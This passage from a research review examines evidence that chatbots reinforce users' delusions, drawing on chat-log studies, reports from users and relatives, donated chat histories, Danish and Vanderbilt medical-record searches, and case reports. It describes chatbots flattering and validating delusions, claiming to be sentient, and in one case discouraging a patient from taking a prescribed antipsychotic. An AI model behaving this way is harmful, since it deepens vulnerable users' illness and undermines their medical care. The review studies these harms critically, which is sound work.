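### Whether the user or the chatbot drives the belief

Radio and television shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. A chatbot might likewise echo a belief that would have grown anyway. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, compares this explanation with one in which the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's delusions.

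The researchers' model predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion from the messages that came before it. Every delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this influence fades as the conversation continues. Influences from several messages can add up if new ones arrive before the old ones have faded. The model estimates four influences separately:

| Influence | Turns until half of it fades | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
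|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | × 3.0 |
| User on themselves | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect fades quickly, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user is larger. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the greatest effect on what it writes next. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

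The model fitted the logs significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from it. They conclude that the chatbot and the user influence each other. This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict what happens next in another. It is weaker than ordinary causation. For example, people put up umbrellas before it rains, so umbrellas help to predict rain without causing it.

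Labelling errors probably account for some of the chatbot's estimated influence on users, though nobody knows how much. In the validation sample, the annotator missed two of the ten user messages that the human majority considered delusional, and wrongly flagged four others. Suppose a user hints at a delusion and the chatbot's reply echoes it. If the annotator misses the hint but flags the reply, and the user's next message is openly delusional, the chatbot appears to have introduced the delusion. The model treats every label as correct, so it would count such cases as the chatbot's influence on the user.

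The influence of a chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones has better support, because Weilnhammer and colleagues also found it experimentally by replacing concerning replies in their audit. If the same is true in real conversations, making chatbots agree with users less would solve only part of the problem. A chatbot would also have to detect that its earlier replies were wrong, even over the last fifty messages, and tell the user. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can do this, which a test that scores only the first bad reply would not measure.

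### Reports from users and relatives

Chat logs seldom show what happened to the user's job, marriage or health. Morrin and colleagues studied 185 reports from accounts that the Human Line Project collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. They kept 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly parents, siblings, children and partners. The median age of the people affected was 35.

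Pairs of raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones, and 47 of the 102 reports involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Thirty-nine of the 185 people had entered hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four of the accounts from other people described a death by suicide.

The raters found that a chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports with delusions. The true number may be higher, because many people may not have mentioned it. In the Stanford-led study, the annotator found at least five messages endorsing a delusion in every participant's log. The raters found that chatbots had challenged the person's beliefs in only three of the 185 reports, but people who fill in a form about harm have little reason to describe a chatbot's good replies.

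Users and the people around them gave very different accounts:

| Mentioned in the report | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight (not recognising one's own illness) | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

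Much of this difference probably reflects what each group could see. A wife may notice that her husband has stopped seeing his friends without having read his chats. He knows what the chatbot told him but may not realise that he is ill. Relatives may also report more severe cases, since a family is unlikely to fill in a form about a mild one. A study that used only one kind of report would therefore give a distorted picture of either the chatbot's behaviour or its consequences.

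The forms also differed, as relatives were asked directly about isolation but not about earlier diagnoses. The study's overall figure for previous mental illness is therefore misleading. Only 32.4% of the 185 reports mentioned one, compared with 54.7% of the reports users made about themselves, so the figure doesn't show that the other two-thirds of people had been well. The raters also judged that 44.9% of the reports described a possible first episode of mental illness, but their agreement on this was low (kappa = 0.35).

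Eighty-six reports gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and expanded ChatGPT's memory. These changes may have contributed to the harm, but the dates may also cluster in this period because the form opened in August, when recent events would have been freshest in people's minds. People who became ill in 2024 might have been less likely to find the form, and those who became ill in January 2026 might not yet have been ready to complete it.

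Interviews can help show how an episode developed. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. They had often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. Some began to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority, and several came to believe that it was alive. Some then publicised their work or pursued patents. The interviewees were recalling a confused period, and people tend to remember such periods as more orderly than they were. Comparing each interview with the person's chat log would show how far the two agree.

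### What choosing cases by outcome allows

All of these studies chose people because something had already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to begin studying a rare harm, because a random sample of a few thousand users might contain hardly any serious cases. Researchers can use the cases they collect to describe what happens, find patterns worth testing and build evaluations such as *DelusionEval* from real conversations. One authentic log is also enough to prove that a chatbot can encourage a suicidal user.

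Researchers can sometimes use chat logs to trace where an idea came from. In the Stanford-led study, one user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot produced a framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. The chatbot clearly contributed to the content of that belief, but the log cannot show whether the user would have developed some other delusion without it.

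These studies also cannot give a rate of harm. The 102 reports with delusions are 55% of the usable reports sent to a support group, so they don't show what share of chatbot users develop delusions. Dividing the organisation's 350 cases by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a rate either, because most people who come to harm have probably never heard of the form, and some who complete it may be mistaken about the cause.

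Causes are even harder to establish, because the researchers have no comparison group of unharmed users. Suppose a team collects logs from 100 harmed users and finds that 90 of them had highly sycophantic conversations. The team then collects logs from 100 people who used chatbots just as heavily but came to no harm. The table shows three possible results. The odds ratio is the odds of highly sycophantic conversations among the harmed users (90 ÷ 10 = 9) divided by the same odds among the unharmed users.

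| Unharmed heavy users with highly sycophantic conversations | Odds ratio | Sycophantic conversations are |
|---:|---:|---|
| 50 of 100 | 9.0 | much more common among harmed users |
| 90 of 100 | 1.0 | equally common in both groups |
| 97 of 100 | 0.3 | less common among harmed users |

The share among harmed users is 90% in every row, but the conclusion changes completely. Studies of harmed users provide only that 90% figure. The middle row is plausible because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT while GPT-4o was its default model, and many of them must have received a lot of flattery.

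Even an odds ratio of 9 would not prove that a chatbot's agreement causes delusions, because people who are already becoming delusional may draw more agreement from it. And if every user had received the same flattery, this kind of comparison could not detect its effect, because there would be no users without it. But a comparison would at least show which features of harmed users' logs are unusual, and researchers need the chat histories of ordinary users to make one.

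Some features seem more likely than others to pass this test. Unharmed users probably receive plenty of affirmation too, so we learn little from how often it appears in the logs. It would be more surprising if a chatbot regularly told ordinary users that it was sentient, or did so in 21% of its messages. Moore and colleagues state that their codes describe what happened to their participants and cannot be used to identify a delusional conversation.

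### Consent, privacy and distress

University ethics boards approved both the Stanford-led study and the King's study. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports that all participants gave informed consent, but the participant who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot could not have donated that conversation, so someone else must have supplied it. A bereaved relative may want the facts known, and may also be taking legal action. Such a log may contain romantic or sexual messages that the dead person would never have shown to family or researchers.

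Studying transcripts also puts other people's privacy at risk. A user who spends months talking to a chatbot will probably mention a spouse, colleagues and friends, none of whom agreed to take part. In the King's study, 12 of the people who reported their own experiences were under 18.

The Stanford-led team used software to replace names, email addresses and telephone numbers with invented ones. For *DelusionEval*, eight researchers then read the excerpts and removed identifying details that the software had missed. This took so much work that they limited the published excerpts to about 20 messages and kept the longer histories private. The licence forbids using the data for surveillance, insurance or employment screening.

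Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Some participants had already told their stories to the press, and a reader who remembers an article could recognise them by an unusual theory. Other people in such episodes have published their discoveries under their own names, often with the chatbot's help, and a search for a distinctive phrase might find them.

Privacy also limits how far others can check the work. For *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the researchers plan to release a label for each message but none of the text. Another team could rerun the statistical model but could not tell whether the annotator had mistaken a joke or a poem for a delusion. Letting approved researchers read the logs in a secure facility would be a reasonable compromise.

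Mehta and colleagues warn against using their annotator to diagnose people, screen populations or restrict accounts, because it makes too many mistakes and may mislabel religious or cultural beliefs. They add that someone could use similar methods to find vulnerable users and exploit them.

Reading these logs can be distressing. Automated annotation means researchers don't have to read most of the 391,562 messages, but the people who check the annotations see a higher proportion of the worst ones. Two researchers read all 214 messages that the annotator had flagged as suicidal or violent, including some from people in real danger. The paper's ethics statement mentions training in research with human subjects, but not psychological support for the readers or limits on how much they read. Teams planning larger studies should provide both.

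## Collecting the chat histories of ordinary users

The most practical way to get chat histories from people who never reported harm is data donation, in which users export their histories and give them to researchers, usually for a small payment.

### How a donation works

Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, describe a collection of donated ChatGPT histories called InVivoGPT. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe another, from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A donation has five steps:

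1. The researchers recruit people through a website that pays for small online tasks, and check that they use the chatbot.
2. Each person asks the developer for a copy of their data. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to that copy.
3. Software on the person's own device strips out names, email addresses and other identifiers. The InVivoGPT team instead left out the file that holds account details.
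4. The person uploads the remaining data to the researchers' server.
5. The person answers a survey, which the researchers link to the chats.

Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey and up to $5 for extra files. Half of their donors lived in the United States, where people generally can't rely on the GDPR. Those donors could take part because OpenAI lets users well beyond Europe export their data.

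A ChatGPT export gives the time of each message and the model that replied. It can also include what ChatGPT stored in its memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) found 2,050 memory entries in the exports of 80 InVivoGPT donors. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure. A researcher could use these entries to check whether ChatGPT had stored a user's delusion, but not whether the entry influenced a later reply.

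Stripping out more information protects donors better but can make the data useless for studying harm. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Dona that discards the text of messages before anything leaves the user's browser and keeps details such as their times and lengths. Researchers can use those details to study how evenly two people take part in a conversation, but not to tell whether a chatbot endorsed a delusion.

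### Who has donated

A third collection comes from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users shared their chat histories.

Researchers can also get chats from a company that runs a panel of donors. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used a panel from Measure Protocol, which pays US users who agree to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. The researchers received the chats without direct identifiers. A ready-made panel saves researchers from recruiting donors themselves, but they can study only what the company has collected. Wang and colleagues could also learn little about Gemini, which accounted for fewer than 4% of the conversations they analysed.

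| Collection | Donors | Size | Countries |
|---|---:|---|---|
| InVivoGPT | 300 | 138,231 conversations | US, Germany, Italy, Spain, France |
| Four-country panel | 1,252 | 202,590 conversations | India, Nigeria, Brazil, Pakistan |
| Prolific sample | 767 | about 187,000 conversations | US, UK, Canada |
| Measure Protocol panel | 2,626 | over 1.1 million user messages | US |

None of these is a random sample of chatbot users. InVivoGPT admitted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The donors in the four-country panel all did paid tasks online, and two-thirds of them were men. But nobody had to report a harm to take part, so the donors can serve as a comparison group.

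### What public chat datasets miss

Researchers can download millions of chats without recruiting anyone. The best-known source is WildChat, which comes from a third-party chatbot service built on OpenAI's models. The service's users knew in advance that their conversations would become research data. Karnam and colleagues compared WildChat with InVivoGPT, counting one user message and the reply as a turn. They also selected 300 heavy WildChat users who met InVivoGPT's entry requirements.

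| | WildChat, all users | WildChat, heavy users | InVivoGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users | 2,641,054 | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days of activity | 2.2 | 333 | 714 |

Heavy use explains only a small part of the gap in turns per conversation, since the heavy WildChat users still averaged 2.6. Karnam and colleagues suspect that people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. People may also have used WildChat for quick questions and kept their long conversations in their own ChatGPT accounts. Either way, a researcher who relied on WildChat would see few of the long exchanges in which delusions seem to develop.

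Six turns is about 12 messages, while the 19 harmed users in the Stanford-led study averaged about 82 per conversation. One would expect this difference if long conversations were risky, but a few very long ones raise the study's average.

Complete histories also let researchers judge a reply against what the user said weeks earlier. Advice about fasting, for example, may be harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone who once mentioned an eating disorder. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Gemini to rate the safety of replies in 15,555 health conversations from their four-country panel. About one conversation in five contained a high-risk reply. When Gemini also received a profile of the user drawn from earlier chats, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

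The one-in-five figure may be too high. Each conversation got the score of its worst reply, so a single mistaken rating could make the whole conversation count as high-risk. If Gemini wrongly flagged 4% of replies, it would label 22% of conversations with six safe replies as high-risk. One author found a concrete fault in all 128 high-risk conversations in a sample, but no clinician checked the ratings. The increase is also uncertain, because asking a model to consider a user's vulnerabilities may make it stricter in general.

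### Depression and ChatGPT use

Linking chats to a questionnaire lets researchers compare people by how they feel instead of by what they type. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* with 766 people, apparently from the same Prolific collection. The donors completed the PHQ-8, which asks about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and 195 of them scored 10 or more, indicating at least moderate symptoms.

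| | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations that mention loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations that seek support* | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Health exchanges in which ChatGPT suggested a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% |

*In a subset that over-represents health topics.

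People with more symptoms sought support about twice as often, but ChatGPT suggested professional help to them at nearly the same rate as to others. It also wasn't reliably more sycophantic towards them after the team adjusted for topic, model and other differences. Everyone received flattery, so someone who read only the depressed users' chats could easily have blamed it for their depression.

The labels came from a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and the team did not check them against human judgement. The questionnaire covered two weeks, but the typical donor had been active for 13 months. The main differences remained when the team used only the last 90 days. The study can't show whether ChatGPT affected anyone's symptoms.

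The team also tried to use people's language to identify those who scored 10 or more, but the best model was far too weak for screening. Given one person who scored 10 or more and one who scored lower, it would pick the higher scorer 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Of the people it flagged, 34% had a score of 10 or more, compared with 25% of the whole sample.

Another worry is that people paid to take surveys may let a chatbot answer them. Sehgal and colleagues checked this by matching 408 donors' chats to 712,930 tasks they had submitted on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to about 1% of the submissions, probably too few to explain the differences between the groups.

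### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a companion app, Character.AI. The team recruited US adults who had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. They paid 1,131 people $4 each to complete a survey, and paid 237 of them another $20 each for chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. The team wrote a Chrome extension that exported the chats to the donor's own computer, where the donor could remove sensitive passages. Donors also chose which conversations to share.

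Zhang and colleagues measured companionship in three ways. Only 11.8% of the people surveyed named it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". For the donated chats, one language model summarised each session and another classified the summary. By this measure, 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship session. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* reports the 11.8% and 92.9% figures as findings about students, but Zhang and colleagues surveyed adult users of Character.AI.

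Donors shared about 20 sessions each, so about 93% of them would have at least one companionship session even if only one session in eight were of that kind. The 92.9% figure also conflicts with the paper's finding that 47.8% of donors who had *not* named companionship as their main reason had such a session, unless at least 86% of all donors had named it. Fiction also makes these sessions harder to count. In one session classed as emotional support, the user sought the strength to "carry on their legacy" in an ongoing conflict, which sounds like a character in a story.

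The survey measured well-being with six questions, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. People who used chatbots for companionship scored lower by all three measures:

| Measure of companionship | Difference in well-being | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
| User's description of the relationship | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 |
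| Share of companionship sessions in donated chats | −0.27 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because the measure from the chats is a sliding scale and the others are yes or no. But the measures agree, which suggests that the link does not come only from how people describe themselves.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason, and the team found no sign that chatbot companionship made up for the missing support. The link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more, but only when the team defined companionship by the user's main reason. In the survey as a whole, intensive use was associated with higher well-being, perhaps partly because the intensity scale included a question about being proud to use chatbots.

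Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may seek out companion chatbots, so the chatbots may not have caused their unhappiness. This explanation is more likely because half of the questions concern loneliness, support and belonging. People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely will score lower on these even if it has no effect on them.

#### Correcting for who donated

Compared with the other people surveyed, donors had used Character.AI for longer, confided in chatbots more and reported lower well-being. According to the paper's text, they also used chatbots more intensively, but its table shows the opposite.

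To adjust for such differences, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which has two equations. One uses all 1,131 people to predict each person's chance of donating from their age, gender, relationship status and length of use. The other predicts well-being among the donors and includes an extra term for how unexpected each donation was:

donor's expected well-being = prediction from chats and background + c × λ

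λ is larger for people who seemed unlikely to donate. It is 0.80 for someone with a 50% predicted chance of donating and 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance. A person who donates despite a low predicted chance probably had a strong motive that the survey missed, such as distress. If people like this also report low well-being, the estimate of c is negative, and the estimated effect of companionship no longer includes that part of their unhappiness.

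This correction works best when the data include a variable that affects the decision to donate but not well-being. Zhang and colleagues had no such variable, because every variable in their donation equation also appears in their main well-being equation. Their correction therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured motives follow a bell curve. A future study could do better by randomly offering people either $10 or $30 to donate, because the size of the offer would affect who donates but not how happy they were beforehand. The model would still correct only for who donated, not for which chats they picked.

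### How many donors a rare harm requires

OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 7 in 10,000 users in a given week. If a harm is equally common and n randomly chosen users donate their chat histories, the chance that at least one of them is affected is 1 − 0.9993ⁿ.

| Donors | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 (InVivoGPT) | 0.2 | 19% |
| 767 (Prolific sample) | 0.5 | 42% |
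| 1,252 (four-country panel) | 0.9 | 58% |
| 2,626 (Measure Protocol panel) | 1.8 | 84% |
| 4,280 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 22,000 | 15 | almost 100% |

If researchers searched all 1,252 histories in the four-country panel and found no cases, they could rule out only rates above about 0.24%, more than three times the assumed rate. They would need about 22,000 donors to estimate the rate to within 50% of its true value. At the Prolific sample's donation rate of 27%, they would have to find more than 80,000 eligible people. Paying the 22,000 donors would cost about $154,000 at InVivoGPT's rate for a survey and conversations, or $528,000 at the Character.AI study's rate.

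The real number could be lower, because OpenAI's figure covers one week while a donated history may cover years, which gives signs of illness more time to appear. It could also be higher, because people having a psychotic episode may not take online surveys.

Even with 22,000 donors, most of the people a detector flagged would be flagged wrongly, but researchers can contact donors again. Sehgal and colleagues asked their 767 donors for more data months later, and 425 provided it. If donors agreed in advance, clinicians could interview those whose chats looked worrying.

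Starting with people whose diagnosis is already known would be much cheaper. Zhao and colleagues describe a design in which researchers recruit patients and a comparison group, then collect the same months of history from both. Other teams have already used this design with social media posts. With chat logs, it could test whether patients' chatbots had been unusually sycophantic, but it would not measure how often harm occurs.

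### People and chats that donations miss

Many people who say they would donate their data never do. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those succeeded in donating, or roughly 27% of the total. The share was the same in the Prolific sample and 21% in the Character.AI study. Trust in researchers made donation more likely in the Facebook study. Users who believe that someone is spying on them will probably refuse, while those who believe they have made a great discovery may be eager to share it, and nobody knows which tendency is stronger.

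The 425 people who donated their chat histories to Sehgal and colleagues again had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who did not. This is mildly reassuring, but everyone in that comparison had already donated once, so we can infer little from it about the people who refused the first time.

Even a willing donor's history has gaps. Users can delete an embarrassing or frightening conversation before they export the rest. They may also have had it on another chatbot. Of the 408 donors whose records Sehgal and colleagues analysed, 76.5% used another chatbot more than once a month. A donor who sent few messages in ChatGPT one month could have been using Character.AI heavily.

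Asking donors about the missing chats would only partly help. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people to study how often they asked a chatbot to make personal judgements or decisions for them. The donors underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw the results. The team's tool gives each donor an analysis of their own chats, which might attract people who care little about a payment of a few dollars.

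Donated chats also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. In the four-country panel, 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations concerned a dependant, such as a child, as did 9% in Pakistan and 6% in Brazil. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) describe a further round of automated redaction after upload, which replaced names and locations with generic labels. They still found personal health information in 21.31% of the conversations they examined. Someone who knows the family may still recognise a child by a rare illness after the mother's name is removed.

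Companion apps are the hardest products to study this way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose ChatGPT because its built-in export gives users a complete history with dates and times. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own exporter for Character.AI, and they suspect that installing it put off people who were less comfortable with computers. Such a tool can also stop working when the company redesigns its website. Europeans can use Article 15 to request their data from a companion app, but formats differ between companies and change over time, so researchers may need new software for each format. Because Zhang and colleagues surveyed only adults, their results may not apply to teenagers such as Sewell Setzer.

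## Counting cases in medical records and surveys

Medical records usually include a diagnosis, which donated chat histories rarely do because nobody has examined the donor. A hospital with electronic records can search the files of every patient it has treated and use the number of patients as a denominator, which reports sent to a support group lack. But a file contains only what a clinician learned about a patient's chatbot use and thought worth writing down.

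### The Danish record search

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard published the earliest search of this kind. They used records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, staff there wrote more than ten million notes about 53,974 patients. The team searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT for common ones (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

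The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes separately and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 patients, or 0.07% of all patients whose records were searched. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five), where patients used chatbots to fixate on calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

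The standard for possible harm was broad enough that a patient who asked a chatbot about suicide methods could count, whatever the chatbot replied. The notes also can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. He also thinks part of the rise in such notes came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

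### The Vanderbilt record search

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used a narrower definition at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched for AI-related keywords in notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters discarded the irrelevant matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups:

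- 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use;
- 28 patients whose delusions involved AI, but whose notes mentioned no chatbot use;
- 17 patients who had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

Separating the first two groups was important because someone can believe that an AI is controlling them without ever using ChatGPT. The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher settled the disagreements. If that percentage refers to the 73 patients, kappa is about 0.79, which indicates good agreement. However, the raters were interpreting clinical notes, which may misdescribe the chats.

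| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients in the denominator | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| What counted as a case | Any possible harm to mental health | Worsened psychosis |
| Cases per 100,000 patients | 70 | 13 |
| 95% confidence interval | 50 to 97 | 9 to 19 |

Much of the difference comes from the definitions. If we count only the 11 Danish patients with delusions, the Danish rate falls to about 20 per 100,000, and its interval of 10 to 36 overlaps with Vanderbilt's.

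Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 users whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. That is plausible, but first-episode patients also tend to be young, and young people use chatbots more. Doctors probably also ask more questions when they meet a patient for the first time.

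A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean that the person had been well before it. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 24 of outpatient treatment. Using the four roles proposed by Torous and his colleagues, the team judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms in 18 cases, been the object of the delusion in six, and been a catalyst for new symptoms in only three.

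#### Whether the rate matches OpenAI's

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania is about five times the 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report, though they write that their figure "converges with" it. The two measure such different things that even an exact match would mean little. The Danish rate is also 0.07%, by coincidence.

OpenAI counted people in a single week, while the Vanderbilt search covered about 176 weeks. If each of the 28 patients showed signs for four weeks, an average of 0.64 patients would have shown them each week (28 × 4 ÷ 176), or 0.0003% of the 215,712. OpenAI's figure is more than 200 times as high. The true gap is smaller, because Vanderbilt did not treat all 215,712 patients at once, but OpenAI's figure would still be more than 20 times as high if only a tenth were in treatment in any week.

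A large gap between the two figures is expected, because OpenAI's includes people ChatGPT had not harmed, while Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whose clinicians had described chatbot use that made the patient worse. Many of the Vanderbilt patients in the denominator may also never have used a chatbot.

The team also counted only cases in patients diagnosed with psychosis but divided by everyone who received mental health care, including people with conditions such as depression or anxiety. The rate is therefore not conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, although the team describes it that way. If 5% of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among that 5% would be 28 ÷ 10,786, or 0.26%, which is 20 times the published figure.

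#### Whether GPT-4o caused the rise

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That timing is about what one would expect if GPT-4o had been no worse than other models. Bergson and colleagues note that the timing coincides with the model's known sycophancy, though they say their design cannot establish causation.

The period after the release made up 57% of the time searched, and many more people were using chatbots by then. The table shows how many of the 28 cases would have come after the release if the risk per user had never changed.

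| Assumed number of chatbot users | Cases expected after GPT-4o's release |
|---|---:|
| Constant throughout | 16 |
| Rising in a straight line from zero | 23 |
| Rising along a curve that fits OpenAI's figures | 26 |
| *Cases observed* | *24* |

The curve starts at zero at ChatGPT's launch and reaches 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. Vanderbilt's patients may have taken up chatbots sooner or later than the rest of the world, so the figure of 26 is rough. Clinicians' growing awareness would also have concentrated recorded cases towards the end of the period. The final eight months came after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases.

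None of this shows that GPT-4o was harmless, and it did badly in tests with simulated users. A better test with medical records would compare cases per chatbot user before and after August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model.

### Cases that clinicians do not record

The confidence intervals cover only chance. Under-recording could distort the rates much more, and its effect is simple to calculate:

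true cases = recorded cases ÷ share of cases that clinicians record

Suppose that Vanderbilt's clinicians asked a random fraction of their patients about chatbots, that patients always answered truthfully, and that no case came to light in any other way.

| Share of patients asked | True cases | Rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 28 | 0.013% |
| 50% | 56 | 0.026% |
| 20% | 140 | 0.065% |
| 10% | 280 | 0.13% |
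| 5% | 560 | 0.26% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Danish staff mentioned chatbots in the notes of only 0.23% of patients. If a fifth of those patients had ever used one, staff recorded chatbot use for about one user in 86. But multiplying the 38 cases by 86 would be wrong, because a clinician is much more likely to note that a patient believes ChatGPT is a prophet than that a patient uses it for everyday tasks such as planning dinner.

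Clinicians often learn about a patient's chatbot use because the patient or a relative tells them. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had admitted a dozen people with psychosis that year after they had spent excessive time with chatbots. Most of them told him about their chatbot use and showed him transcripts, and relatives told him about the others. Chatbot use could easily go unrecorded when a patient lives alone and is embarrassed about the chats. Kahlon and colleagues add that some patients admit to using a chatbot but do not disclose what they told it.

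Asking every patient about AI use would solve part of the problem. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposes that clinicians ask how and why a patient uses AI, how attached the patient is to it, and how it affects the patient's sense of reality and daily life, and that they also cover risk. A hospital that asked every new psychiatric patient these questions for a few months would learn how many cases its ordinary notes miss.

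### What a case report can establish

A clinician who sees the patient and reads the chatbot transcript can establish much more than someone who reads only the medical notes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department in England. A week earlier he had taken a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights, and he believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

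He gave the doctors a transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o, which began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in hospital. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT replied that he "might be a prototype for what's next". When he asked what mania was, it suggested he was unlikely to be manic because he was seeking help. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. The transcript contains no request for flattery, though he could have made one in another chat.

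The best evidence that ChatGPT affected him concerns his treatment. Emergency doctors had prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. He might have refused it anyway, since he did so again weeks later, after he had agreed to restrictions on his chatbot use. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative.

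*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on the chat logs of a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". She was taking a prescription stimulant and had started using the chatbot after 36 hours without sleep.

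Her psychosis cleared up in hospital but returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep again while travelling. This time the delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which now used GPT-5 and was, she found, "much harder to manipulate". The relapse suggests that she could become delusional without a flattering chatbot. It doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first episode, which may have supplied the ideas for the second. Pierre and colleagues conclude from her logs that ChatGPT had clearly helped the original delusions to form.

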